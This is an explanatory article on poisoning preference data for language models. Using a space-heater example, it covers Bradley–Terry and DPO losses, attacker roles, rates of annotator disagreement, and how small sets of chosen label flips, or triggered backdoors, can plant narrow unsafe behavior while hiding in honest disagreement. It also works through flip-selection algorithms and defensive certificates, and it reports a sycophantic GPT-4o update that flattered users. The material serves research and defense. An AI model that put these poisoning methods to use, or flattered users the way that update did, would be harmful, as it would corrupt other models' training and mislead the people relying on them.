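# Poisoning preference data at low rates under cover of normal annotator disagreement

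## How do preference labels shape a language model, and who could corrupt them?

Preference data poisoning is an attack on the training of a language model. Chatbot developers collect judgments about which of two answers is better, and they adjust the model until it tends to produce answers like the preferred ones. Someone who controls some of those judgments can push the model in a direction its developers never intended. Honest judges often disagree, so a dishonest judgment does not stand out.

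Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training that follows a model's general training on web text into three parts: instruction tuning, where the model learns to imitate good answers; preference tuning; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference tuning mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to write down as rules. Developers have also used it from early on to make models less harmful, which is one reason an attacker might target it.

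### One pair, from annotator to finished model

Suppose a model that can already follow instructions produces two answers to the prompt "Can I leave a space heater on while I sleep?" The cautious answer is two blunt sentences: no, switch it off, it could start a fire. The relaxed answer is friendly and neatly organized, and its advice is that a modern heater with a tip-over switch is fine overnight. An annotator, usually someone working for the developer or a contractor, picks one. The prompt, the two answers and the label recording the choice make up a preference pair. In this example, the annotator picks the cautious answer.

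Many interfaces ask annotators how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight steps, but Lambert notes that training commonly reduces the reply to a binary signal, so a hesitant choice counts as much as an emphatic one. The preferred answer may also be incorrect, since the annotator only has to judge it better than the alternative.

The usual way to turn such choices into mathematics is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward. Write x for the prompt, y and z for the two answers, and r for the reward:

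P(y preferred to z | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Here the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, called the margin. A margin of 0 gives a 50% chance that an annotator picks y, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 2 gives 88%. Under this formula, about 12 in 100 honest annotators should pick the other answer even when the margin is 2.

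In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer next trains a reward model to estimate these scores. It is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each pair in which the annotator preferred y, training tries to reduce the loss

−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z))

Suppose the reward model already scores the cautious heater answer 2 points above the relaxed one. The loss is then 0.13, and the next training step pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.12. If somebody has reversed the label, the loss is 2.13 and the step pushes the margin down with a weight of 0.88. The same parameters score every answer, so the step may also raise or lower the scores of advice about candles or electric blankets.

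The last step tunes the language model itself. The developer looks for the model that maximizes

(average reward of its answers) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is its frozen starting copy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities they assign to answers differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers roughly like those in its training data, and without a penalty the answers can collapse into a few high-scoring ones. During this step, the model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. No annotator takes part, so a corrupted label affects this step only through the reward model's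 scores.

Rafailov and colleagues then showed how to do without a separate reward model, in a method they named direct preference optimization (DPO). The model that maximizes the objective above has a known form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between rewards, and Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the language model and its starting copy:

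−log σ( β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) − β log(π(z|x) / π₀(z|x)) )

In effect, an answer's reward is now β times the log of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began. To reach a margin of 2, the two answers' log-ratios must differ by 20 if β is 0.1, but only by 4 if β is 0.5. A smaller β therefore lets the labels move the model further from its starting point.

Under DPO, a reversed label acts directly on the language model, so each training step on that pair makes the relaxed answer more likely relative to the cautious one. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) measure this effect for log-linear policies, a simplified class of model in which the probability of an answer depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that reversing one label changes the gradient (the direction and size of the training step)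 by β times the difference between the two answers' features, regardless of the stage of training. In the heater example, reversing the label at a margin of 2 turns an upward push of 0.12 into a downward push of 0.88, a change of 1. At a margin of 0, an upward push of 0.5 becomes a downward push of 0.5, which is also a change of 1. For policies outside this class, the change generally depends on the current state of the model, which makes it much harder for an attacker to calculate.

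### The vocabulary of poisoning

A *label flip* reverses the label on the heater pair so that the relaxed answer wins, but leaves the prompt and both answers unchanged. In *data injection*, the attacker chooses the labels and also adds new pairs about heaters or rewrites a prompt or an answer. The *poisoning rate* is the share of all training pairs that the attacker controls. An attacker who controls 500 of 100,000 pairs has a poisoning rate of 0.5%, even if most of those 500 labels are honest.

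A *trigger* is a pattern in the prompt, such as the invented product code HX-40. A model has a *backdoor* if it recommends leaving heaters on when HX-40 appears in the question but not otherwise. It has a *narrow behavior* with no trigger if it gives that advice to everyone who asks about heaters and behaves normally on every other subject. The two can be combined in a trigger that works only on questions about heaters.

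The *attack success rate* is the share of test prompts on which the planted behavior appears. If 150 of 200 heater questions get the relaxed advice, the rate is 75%. That number means little without knowing how often an unpoisoned model gives the same advice, and it also depends on how the answers are judged. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, scored answers with a reward model they had trained on clean data. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, used another language model to judge whether each open-ended answer contained the planted content, and also ran a separate multiple-choice test. Success rates from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

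### Four attackers

| Attacker | Prompt | Answers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator who only labels | Fixed | Fixed | Chooses |
| Annotator who also writes prompts | Writes | The model produces them | Chooses |
| Contributor to, or editor of, a public dataset | Writes | Writes | Chooses |
| Ordinary user with feedback buttons | Writes | The model produces them | Votes, if the developer uses the vote |

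Control over the data increases from the labels-only annotator to the dataset editor. The ordinary user is harder to rank, because they have more freedom than the labels-only annotator in one respect but can be much less certain that their input will be used.

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) study an annotator who can change preference labels but nothing else. They call this arguably the most realistic case, which is fair because an annotator's job is to choose labels. Such an annotator cannot add a trigger such as HX-40 to prompts, but can still use a pattern that honest prompts already contain. The survey *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (2024) describes one such attack, in which altered labels alone led a model to give longer responses to trigger instructions.

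Kusaka and colleagues assume the attacker has access to the entire labeled dataset, and Yang and colleagues let the attacker choose flips from anywhere in the dataset. A hired annotator would normally see only a queue of assigned pairs. The buyer may also discard some of the annotator's work, since Lambert says that teams expect to throw out a good part of a data vendor's early batches because of poor quality. Results about the best possible choice of flips therefore apply better to someone who can read and edit the whole dataset than to one dishonest annotator.

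An annotator who also writes prompts can choose the subject and insert a trigger. Rando and Tramèr study this kind of attacker. Annotators had this dual role in Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, where the person who wrote each prompt also ranked the two answers to it. The attacker still cannot write the answers, so the attack depends on the model producing something harmful enough to reward. The attacker also cannot label the new answers that the model produces during reinforcement learning, but Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the same prompts there, so the trigger appears again. As a precaution, they suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers.

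Somebody who contributes to a public dataset, or edits a copy of it, controls every part of a pair. *Best-of-Venom* (2024), by Baumgärtner and colleagues, uses this control to inject pairs in which the winning answer praises or disparages a chosen entity. Public datasets are a natural place for such an attack because reusing one is much cheaper than collecting new judgments. Lambert reports that a strong language model now does the rating in most of the popular datasets for DPO. Those datasets have no human annotator to bribe, but many people still handle the file before anyone trains on it. The contributor cannot control which other data the developer mixes in or what the developer filters out.

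An ordinary user writes prompts and votes thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answers. Hillel and colleagues list three reasons developers have considered this low-risk: one person's votes vanish among millions, preference tuning supposedly changes tone more than knowledge, and users cannot dictate what the model answers. Their attack works around the third. The user words a prompt so that the model itself will sometimes produce the false statement, then votes for it when it does. Single votes do not form pairs, so the main experiments use Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from separate up and down votes.

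OpenAI has used such votes to train a released model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company thought that user feedback, combined with other changes, had probably amplified the problem. No attacker was involved, but the episode shows that user votes can change a model's behavior and that a bad change can pass the tests before release, since OpenAI's offline evaluations had generally looked good. It does not show how much influence one determined account could have, and OpenAI did not explain how it screens or weights individual votes.

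### What an attacker might want

An attacker's crudest aim is to make the model give worse answers to all kinds of prompts. Careless labeling can do some of this damage without any attacker. This is also the aim that ordinary quality tests are most likely to catch, because the harm appears in whatever the developer tests.

A triggered backdoor is much better hidden, because testers who do not know the trigger see a model that behaves well. Rando and Tramèr's version is universal, so the trigger is meant to unlock harmful answers to any request. However, the attacker has to enter the trigger later or get it into other people's prompts.

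An untriggered narrow behavior needs no such follow-up from the attacker, because everyone who asks about heaters gets the bad advice. *Best-of-Venom* aims for this kind of behavior with slanted treatment of chosen entities. Hillel and colleagues do too, and their targets include invented facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits. Anyone could notice the behavior by asking the right question, but a developer tests a limited list of subjects, which may not include heaters.

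Whatever the attacker's aim, this kind of attack has to meet two conditions. The planted behavior must appear often enough to be useful after all of the training, at a poisoning rate the attacker can plausibly reach, and the data must still look honest. Rando and Tramèr try to conceal the model's behavior by keeping it safe whenever the trigger is absent, but their poisoned pairs would be fairly conspicuous to a person reading them, because the prompt ends with an odd string and the more harmful answer is marked as the harmless one.

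A flipped label on the heater pair would not attract that kind of attention, because some honest annotators would also choose the relaxed answer, either for its tone or because they own a heater with a tip-over switch. If the relaxed answer had suggested draping a blanket over the heater, a flip would be hard to explain as honest disagreement. An attacker who wants cover therefore has to stay near the pairs on which people do disagree, and on many of those the two answers may barely differ in the respect the attacker cares about. The flipped labels also have to look normal as a group. If three hundred flips are all on heaters and all in the same direction, they don't resemble the way honest annotators usually disagree, even if each one looks like a matter of taste.

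## How often do honest annotators disagree, and in what pattern?

Two people who label the same preference pairs commonly disagree on 20% to 40% of them. This is also true of experts and of the researchers who write the labeling instructions.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset is near the bad end of that range. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. They suspected that this sample was unusually hard, since their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. They had chosen workers for the quality of their conversations with the model and did not filter anyone out for disagreeing. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data, so one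 dishonest worker among them would have controlled about 4% of the data on average.

Other projects found somewhat higher agreement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The project hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening does not seem to have raised agreement. In an earlier project on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), the researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts comparing long research reports agreed 71.4% of the time.

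People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants saw the same comparisons again after three days and picked the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that differences in taste between people cannot explain all of the disagreement.

If each annotator independently departs from the majority view with probability ε, two annotators disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε). At a disagreement rate of 27%, ε is about 16%, so a dataset of 100,000 pairs would contain about 16,000 honest minority labels. An attacker with a poisoning rate of 0.5% adds at most 500 more. If the developer had every pair labeled a second time, those 500 could lower the agreement rate by no more than half a point, which is well inside the margin of error for InstructGPT. The overall agreement rate therefore cannot reveal an attack of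 this size.

### Correcting for luck

Two people who answer at random still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned their usual mix of labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. When the two answers appear in random order, each side wins about half the time, so p_e is about 50%. An agreement of 71.4% then gives a kappa of (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.428. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* reports the same value for its experts, using Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators.

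Kappa can differ greatly from raw agreement when one label is much more common than the others. In one check in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how models use remembered preferences, two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time. They used one label so often that chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement, so kappa was −0.010. They agreed on the common case, but the result is no evidence that they agreed on the exceptions. A narrow attack targets the exceptions, so a few hundred poisoned heater pairs barely affect the agreement rate of a large dataset.

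For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets previously released only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who said which answer was better and whether the difference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, so opposite strong preferences count for much more than "slightly better" against "tie". Agreement was low, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

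"Diverging Preferences" counts a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, unless all of them saw a tie or only a slight difference. That covers 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators significantly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, so a dishonest vote on those pairs would look ordinary even if it were emphatic.

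### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by cause. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
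| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disputes are about style or what the user wanted. This helps an attacker because a label records a choice without the reason for it, so a vote for the relaxed heater answer can look like a vote for its tone. Disputes about safety are a less reliable cover. They were fairly common in the MultiPref sample and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample, so the same flipped label might look normal in one dataset and odd in the other. But the samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

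Agreement also depends on how the question is asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports agreement of 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when crowdworkers judged the two separately, but 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. To give an overall preference, annotators have to weigh helpfulness against safety, and people weigh them differently. If safety is a separate question, an annotator can't use the relaxed heater answer's friendly tone to justify voting it the safer one.

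Pushing annotators to agree can make their labels worse. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that disagreement is just error when the task is to count words, but carries information when the task depends on people's beliefs and experience. They retell the story of a study of television violence whose researchers pursued agreement so hard that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as a crime series. Rigid annotation rules could likewise remove much of the disagreement that hides an attacker, but leave the developer with labels that no longer reflect what users want.

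Reward models tend not to reflect disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict the combined HelpSteer2 scores. It scored the two answers in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite answers.

### No separate group of bad annotators

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found no division of honest annotators into a large careful group and a small careless one. Such a division would let a developer remove the careless group and look for poison in what remained. Their main evidence comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is on a scale from 0 to 100. These are ratings of single prompts, so the numbers don't carry over directly to preference pairs.

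One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 under one wording and 0 under another. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared annotators by dividing the variance of each person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. A low ratio means the person rates similar prompts similarly. The ratios varied continuously, with no separate cluster of bad annotators, and traits such as age, education and politics barely predicted them.

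The less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. This makes an attack harder to detect, because honest noise then shifts ratings in the same direction as an attacker who wants a more permissive model would. A weakness of the measure is that someone who carefully separates mild from serious requests on the same theme will also show a high variance.

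Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they describe repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt. Compared with draws from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Verdicts from small panels therefore depend heavily on who is on the panel, but these results do not show that 18.6% of the original verdicts were wrong or that filtering corrected them.

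### Three models of the noise

Whether a set of flipped labels looks suspicious depends on what the developer expects honest noise to look like. The simplest assumption is *uniform noise*, where every label has the same chance ε of coming out reversed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO built on it. If L is the ordinary loss for the recorded label and L′ is the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

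((1 − ε) L − ε L′) / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because the labels contain no information. According to the guide, most real annotation noise is between 5% and 20%. The 16% calculated above is within that range, while the 63% agreement in HH-RLHF would imply about 24%.

If noise were a uniform 16%, 1,000 heater pairs should contain about 160 minority labels, give or take a dozen, and chance would not explain 300. But real noise varies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Stiennon and colleagues saw agreement range from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest, though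 part of that range reflects skill.

Those results fit *closeness noise*, where reversals become more common as two answers get closer in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 2% of honest annotators should choose the lower-scoring answer when the margin is 4, and about 38% when it is 0.5. Bai and colleagues checked this prediction for a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and the model's accuracy followed the Bradley–Terry curve closely. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses the same idea to simulate annotators who judge which of two preferences is stronger, and divides the difference in margins by a temperature τ. Applied to an ordinary pair with a margin of 2, a τ of 2 would raise the share choosing the lower-scoring answer from 12% to 27%. Under closeness noise, honest disagreement hides flipped labels well on near-ties but very little on lopsided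 pairs, whatever their subject.

Closeness in quality also cannot explain all of the disagreement. If two answers are nearly equal in a quality that everyone perceives alike, annotators should have only weak preferences, but they had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

A third possibility is *annotator or subject noise*, where the chance of a reversal depends on who is judging or what the pair is about. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, kappa ranged from 0.503 for law and regulation to 0.348 for the arts. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes estimating a separate flip probability for each pair from the text's length, its predictability under the model, and the margin, without using any information about the annotator.

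The person's condition might matter too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work could shift what annotators reward. They let the reward depend on the annotator's state s and average over the states present in the data:

P(y preferred to z | x) = average over s of σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, z | s))

Suppose the cautious heater answer leads by 2 points when annotators are rested and by 0 when they are exhausted. If half the labels come from exhausted people, the cautious answer wins 69% of the time, and a reward model would learn a margin of about 0.8. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not restore the margin to 2. This effect is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured it. Stiennon and colleagues worried about a related problem, that annotators'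 standards might drift over time. They included the same kind of comparison in most batches, and the results stayed roughly constant.

Noise that depends on the annotator or subject makes an attack easiest to hide, because honest labels can then lean the same way on one subject. For example, three hundred votes for relaxed heater advice might come from a contractor whose staff all own modern heaters. To distinguish this from an attack, a developer would need to know who labeled each pair and how other people would have labeled it.

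### What a single label hides

Developers often lack that second piece of information. Each choice in HH-RLHF came from one person, because the worker picked an answer and the conversation continued from it. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. With only one label per pair, the record can look the same whether annotators would all prefer one answer or would split 60–40.

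Labeling each pair twice measures how often annotators disagree, but not how the disagreement is distributed across pairs. A disagreement rate of 27% could mean that 16% of annotators hold the minority view on every pair. It could also mean that annotators split evenly on 54% of pairs and all agree on the rest. In that second case, natural disagreement would give an attacker plenty of cover on the evenly split pairs and none on the unanimous ones. A third label per pair doesn't distinguish the two cases, since all three annotators would agree on about 60% of pairs in both. With four labels, the expected share of unanimous pairs is 50% in the first case and 53% in the second, and a developer would need a fairly large sample to detect the gap. Repeated labeling is also a possible defense against poisoning, but it multiplies the cost of the data.

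### When AI judges do the labeling

AI judges disagree with each other less than people do. In *TaP* (2025), agreement on 300 samples was close to 80% among human annotators and above 90% among language models. AI judges can also come closer to average human opinion than individual people do. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) measured this for ratings of chatbot answers using Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement measure corrected for chance. OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.583 against the human average, while individual humans averaged 0.320 against the average of the others.

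The errors that remain tend to be shared. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 preference pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with reference labels. The three were 92% accurate on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

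where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth 1.41. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the same judges averaged 71% accuracy and their majority vote reached only 68%, so voting did not help at all.

Part of that correlation may come from mistakes in the reference labels. If a reference label is wrong, every good judge appears to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation hardly changed when they flipped up to 10% of the reference labels at random, but they report this for ten weaker judges, which make many more errors of their own. For a judge that is right 92% of the time, wrong reference labels could account for a much larger share of the errors.

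*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar pattern on a task with better reference labels, where 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. Nine AI judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that comparable human panels are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges across three such datasets, but based this on votes drawn from the pooled human labels rather than on actual groups of people.

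AI labels provide less cover for an attacker who flips scattered labels in a finished dataset, because honest AI labels vary less and the developer can rerun the judge on any pair. An attacker who writes the answers can instead look for wording that misleads the judge. Because the judges share so many errors, wording that misleads one may well mislead the others, and they would then vote unanimously for the false label.

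## Why can a few chosen labels do what many random errors cannot?

Suppose a developer has 40,000 preference pairs, and 200 of them are about space heaters. Annotators preferred the cautious answer in 150 of these and the relaxed answer in 50. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward margin that best fits these labels is the log-odds, log(150/50) = 1.10, so a reward model trained on them would score cautious answers 1.10 points higher than relaxed ones.

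If an attacker flips 50 of the cautious labels (0.125% of the dataset), the split becomes 100 to 100 and the margin is 0. If the attacker flips 100 (0.25%), the relaxed answer wins 150 to 50 and the margin is −1.10.

Random errors at the same rate have almost no effect. Only one pair in 200 is about heaters, so of 50 random flips, an average of 0.25 would fall on heater pairs. Random errors also partly cancel out, because some turn relaxed labels into cautious ones. If every label has the same chance ε of being reversed, the cautious share of the heater labels falls from 0.75 to 0.75 − 0.5ε, which reaches 0.5 only when ε is 0.5.

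| Change to the 40,000 labels | Share flipped | Cautious heater labels (of 200) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 150 | 1.10 |
| 50 chosen flips | 0.125% | 100 | 0 |
| 100 chosen flips | 0.25% | 50 | −1.10 |
| 50 random flips | 0.125% | 149.9 on average | 1.10 |
| 6,400 random flips | 16% | 134 on average | 0.71 |
| 20,000 random flips | 50% | 100 on average | 0 |

Fifty chosen flips therefore have the same effect as 20,000 random ones, because they all concern one subject and favor the same kind of answer. Honest labels can also have both properties, as with the contractor whose staff all own modern heaters, and a model would learn from them exactly as it would from an attack.

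### What the example leaves out

The biggest assumption is that nothing the model learns elsewhere carries over to heaters. A real dataset would also contain pairs about candles and electric blankets, and a model that learns to be cautious about those will probably be more cautious about heaters. Suppose there are 1,000 such pairs, also 75% cautious, and the model treats them all like heater pairs. One margin then has to fit 1,200 labels, and erasing it takes 300 flips, or 0.75% of the dataset. The model would also become indifferent about candles, so the planted behavior would no longer be narrow. Real models are somewhere between complete separation and complete sharing, and the example doesn't show where.

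The example also treats the 200 pairs as interchangeable and assumes that training fits their labels fully. In DPO with β = 0.1, a margin of −1.10 requires the two answers' log-ratios to differ by 11, so training would have to multiply the odds of the relaxed answer over the cautious one by about 59,000. A developer who makes only a few passes over the data may stop long before that. A margin of 0 leaves the odds between the two answers where the starting model had them, so it doesn't make a DPO model neutral.

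Finally, the attacker needs access to the right labels. A worker who labels 4% of the pairs would see, on average, only 8 of the 200 about heaters.

### Each flip gives a fixed push

For the log-linear policies that Yang and colleagues study, a short calculation shows why a flip has the same effect at every stage of training. Let ψ(x, y) be the fixed features of a prompt and answer, and θ the weights that training adjusts:

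π(y|x) = exp(θ · ψ(x, y)) / (sum of exp(θ · ψ(x, y′)) over all possible answers y′)

The dot means that matching entries are multiplied and the results added up. Let y be the answer marked as preferred and z the other one, and write d = ψ(x, y) − ψ(x, z) for the difference between their features. The denominator is the same for both answers, so it cancels from the DPO loss just as Z(x) did. The margin becomes

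m = β (θ − θ₀) · d

where θ₀ holds the starting weights. The gradient of the loss −log σ(m) is then

−β σ(−m) d

Flipping the label swaps the two answers, which reverses the sign of both d and m. The gradient becomes

+β σ(m) d

Subtracting the first from the second gives β (σ(m) + σ(−m)) d. Since σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1, the change is βd. It does not depend on the weights θ, so it is the same at every stage of training. Training moves against the gradient, so adding βd to the gradient pushes the model away from the answer that originally won.

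The push is stronger the more the two answers differ in their features. Two nearly identical answers produce a weak push whichever wins. But annotators can still disagree about answers that differ a great deal, as they might about the blunt, safe heater answer and the friendly, unsafe one, so a disputed pair can produce as strong a push as one on which most annotators agree.

Anyone with the features can calculate before training how hard flipping each label could push the model, without knowing which labels are false. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this as a defense, dropping or downweighting the pairs whose flips could push hardest.

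### Choosing flips that add up to a target

Because each flip has a fixed push, an attacker can compare sets of flips by adding up their pushes. Otherwise, finding the best 50 flips would require training a model on each candidate set, and there are more than 10^165 ways to choose 50 labels from 40,000.

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at some target weights. Let g be the gradient of the original, unpoisoned loss at those weights. Training comes to rest where the gradient is zero, so the pushes from the flipped pairs have to cancel g:

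(sum of βd over the flipped pairs) = −g

Yang and colleagues add a penalty on changes to the weights, which guarantees that the loss has a single minimum. If the pushes cancel g exactly, that minimum is the target. If they leave a small remainder, the final weights end up close to the target.

The attacker now has one fixed vector per pair and wants the smallest set that adds up to −g. This is a sparse selection problem, because the solution uses few of the available vectors. Each vector is used once or not at all, because a label is either flipped or left unchanged.

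In the heater example, every pair has the same feature difference d, pointing toward caution. At a target margin of 0, each of the 150 cautious labels contributes −½βd to the gradient and each of the 50 relaxed labels contributes +½βd, for a total of −50βd. Flipping a cautious label adds βd, so 50 flips cancel the total. At a target margin of −1.10, the total is −100βd, and canceling it takes 100 flips. Counting labels gives the same answers, but the gradient method also works when the pairs have different features.

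It also explains why narrow targets take few flips. Only the 200 heater pairs counteract a change in heater advice, so g is short. If all 40,000 pairs were like the heater pairs, making the model indifferent to caution on every subject would take 10,000 flips.

Yang and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. They limit every feature vector to a length of 1, so a difference between two of them is at most 2 and a push is at most 2β. A set of k pushes can then cancel a length of at most 2βk, and the attacker needs

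k ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If the attacker can tolerate a remainder of length δ, the numerator is ‖g‖ − δ. When the heater difference has the maximum length of 2, and leaving aside the penalty on weight changes, the bound gives exactly 50 flips for erasing the preference and 100 for reversing it. When the difference has a length of 1, the bound falls to 25 and 50, although the attacker still needs 50 and 100.

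Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller β in the formula weakens each push, so more flips may be needed to cancel a fixed g. But g also changes with β, and in the heater example the two effects offset each other. A smaller β can even help an attacker who wants a particular change in the model's odds. Making the relaxed answer 59,049 times more likely, relative to the cautious one, takes a margin of −1.10 when β is 0.1 but only −0.55 when β is 0.05, which reduces the flips needed from 100 to about 77.

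### Hard to solve, and sometimes impossible

Deciding whether any set of flips reaches a given target is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a practical amount of time as the dataset grows. This offers little protection, because an attacker only needs a set that works well enough, even if it isn't the smallest, and some targets are easy to reach. For heaters, flipping any 50 of the cautious labels is enough.

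Yang and colleagues propose a lattice-based search and a much faster greedy search, which repeatedly picks the pair whose push best matches what remains to be cancelled. They tested both on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using features from a frozen copy of DistilBERT, a small language model. In one test they took 50 pairs, secretly chose seven to flip, and defined the target as the result of those flips. Both methods found all seven, the greedy one in about 0.00014 seconds. After retraining, the total difference between the attacked and clean policies' probabilities was 0.224.

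This confirms that the mathematics works, but it doesn't show that an attack works at a low poisoning rate. Seven flips in 50 pairs is 14%, and the larger test used 10 flips in 401 pairs, or 2.5%. The targets were also designed to be reachable, whereas a real attacker may want something that no set of available flips can produce. In a separate comparison, the retrained policy stayed about 0.012 from the target policy even when the search picked many wrong pairs. Yang and colleagues explain that different sets of flips can produce similar models on so little data. The small distance is therefore weak evidence that the search found the right flips.

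Some targets are provably out of reach. Yang and colleagues give two certificates, which are tests that rule out every attack with at most K flips. One of them holds when

(‖g‖ − δ)² > B² (K + μK(K − 1))

Here B is the length of the longest push in the dataset. The coherence μ is the largest similarity between the directions of any two pushes. It is 0 when all the pushes are perpendicular and 1 when some pair lies along the same line. Pushes in different directions combine poorly, so a low μ makes an attack harder.

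If a target needs at least 50 flips by the simple bound and μ is 1, the certificate rules out attacks with up to 49 flips, which adds nothing to that bound. Yang and colleagues measured a coherence of about 0.81 in a random selection of 401 pairs and 0.26 in a selection chosen for variety. For the same target, those values would let the certificate rule out attacks with up to 55 and 96 flips, respectively. If the pushes were perpendicular, it would rule out up to 2,499.

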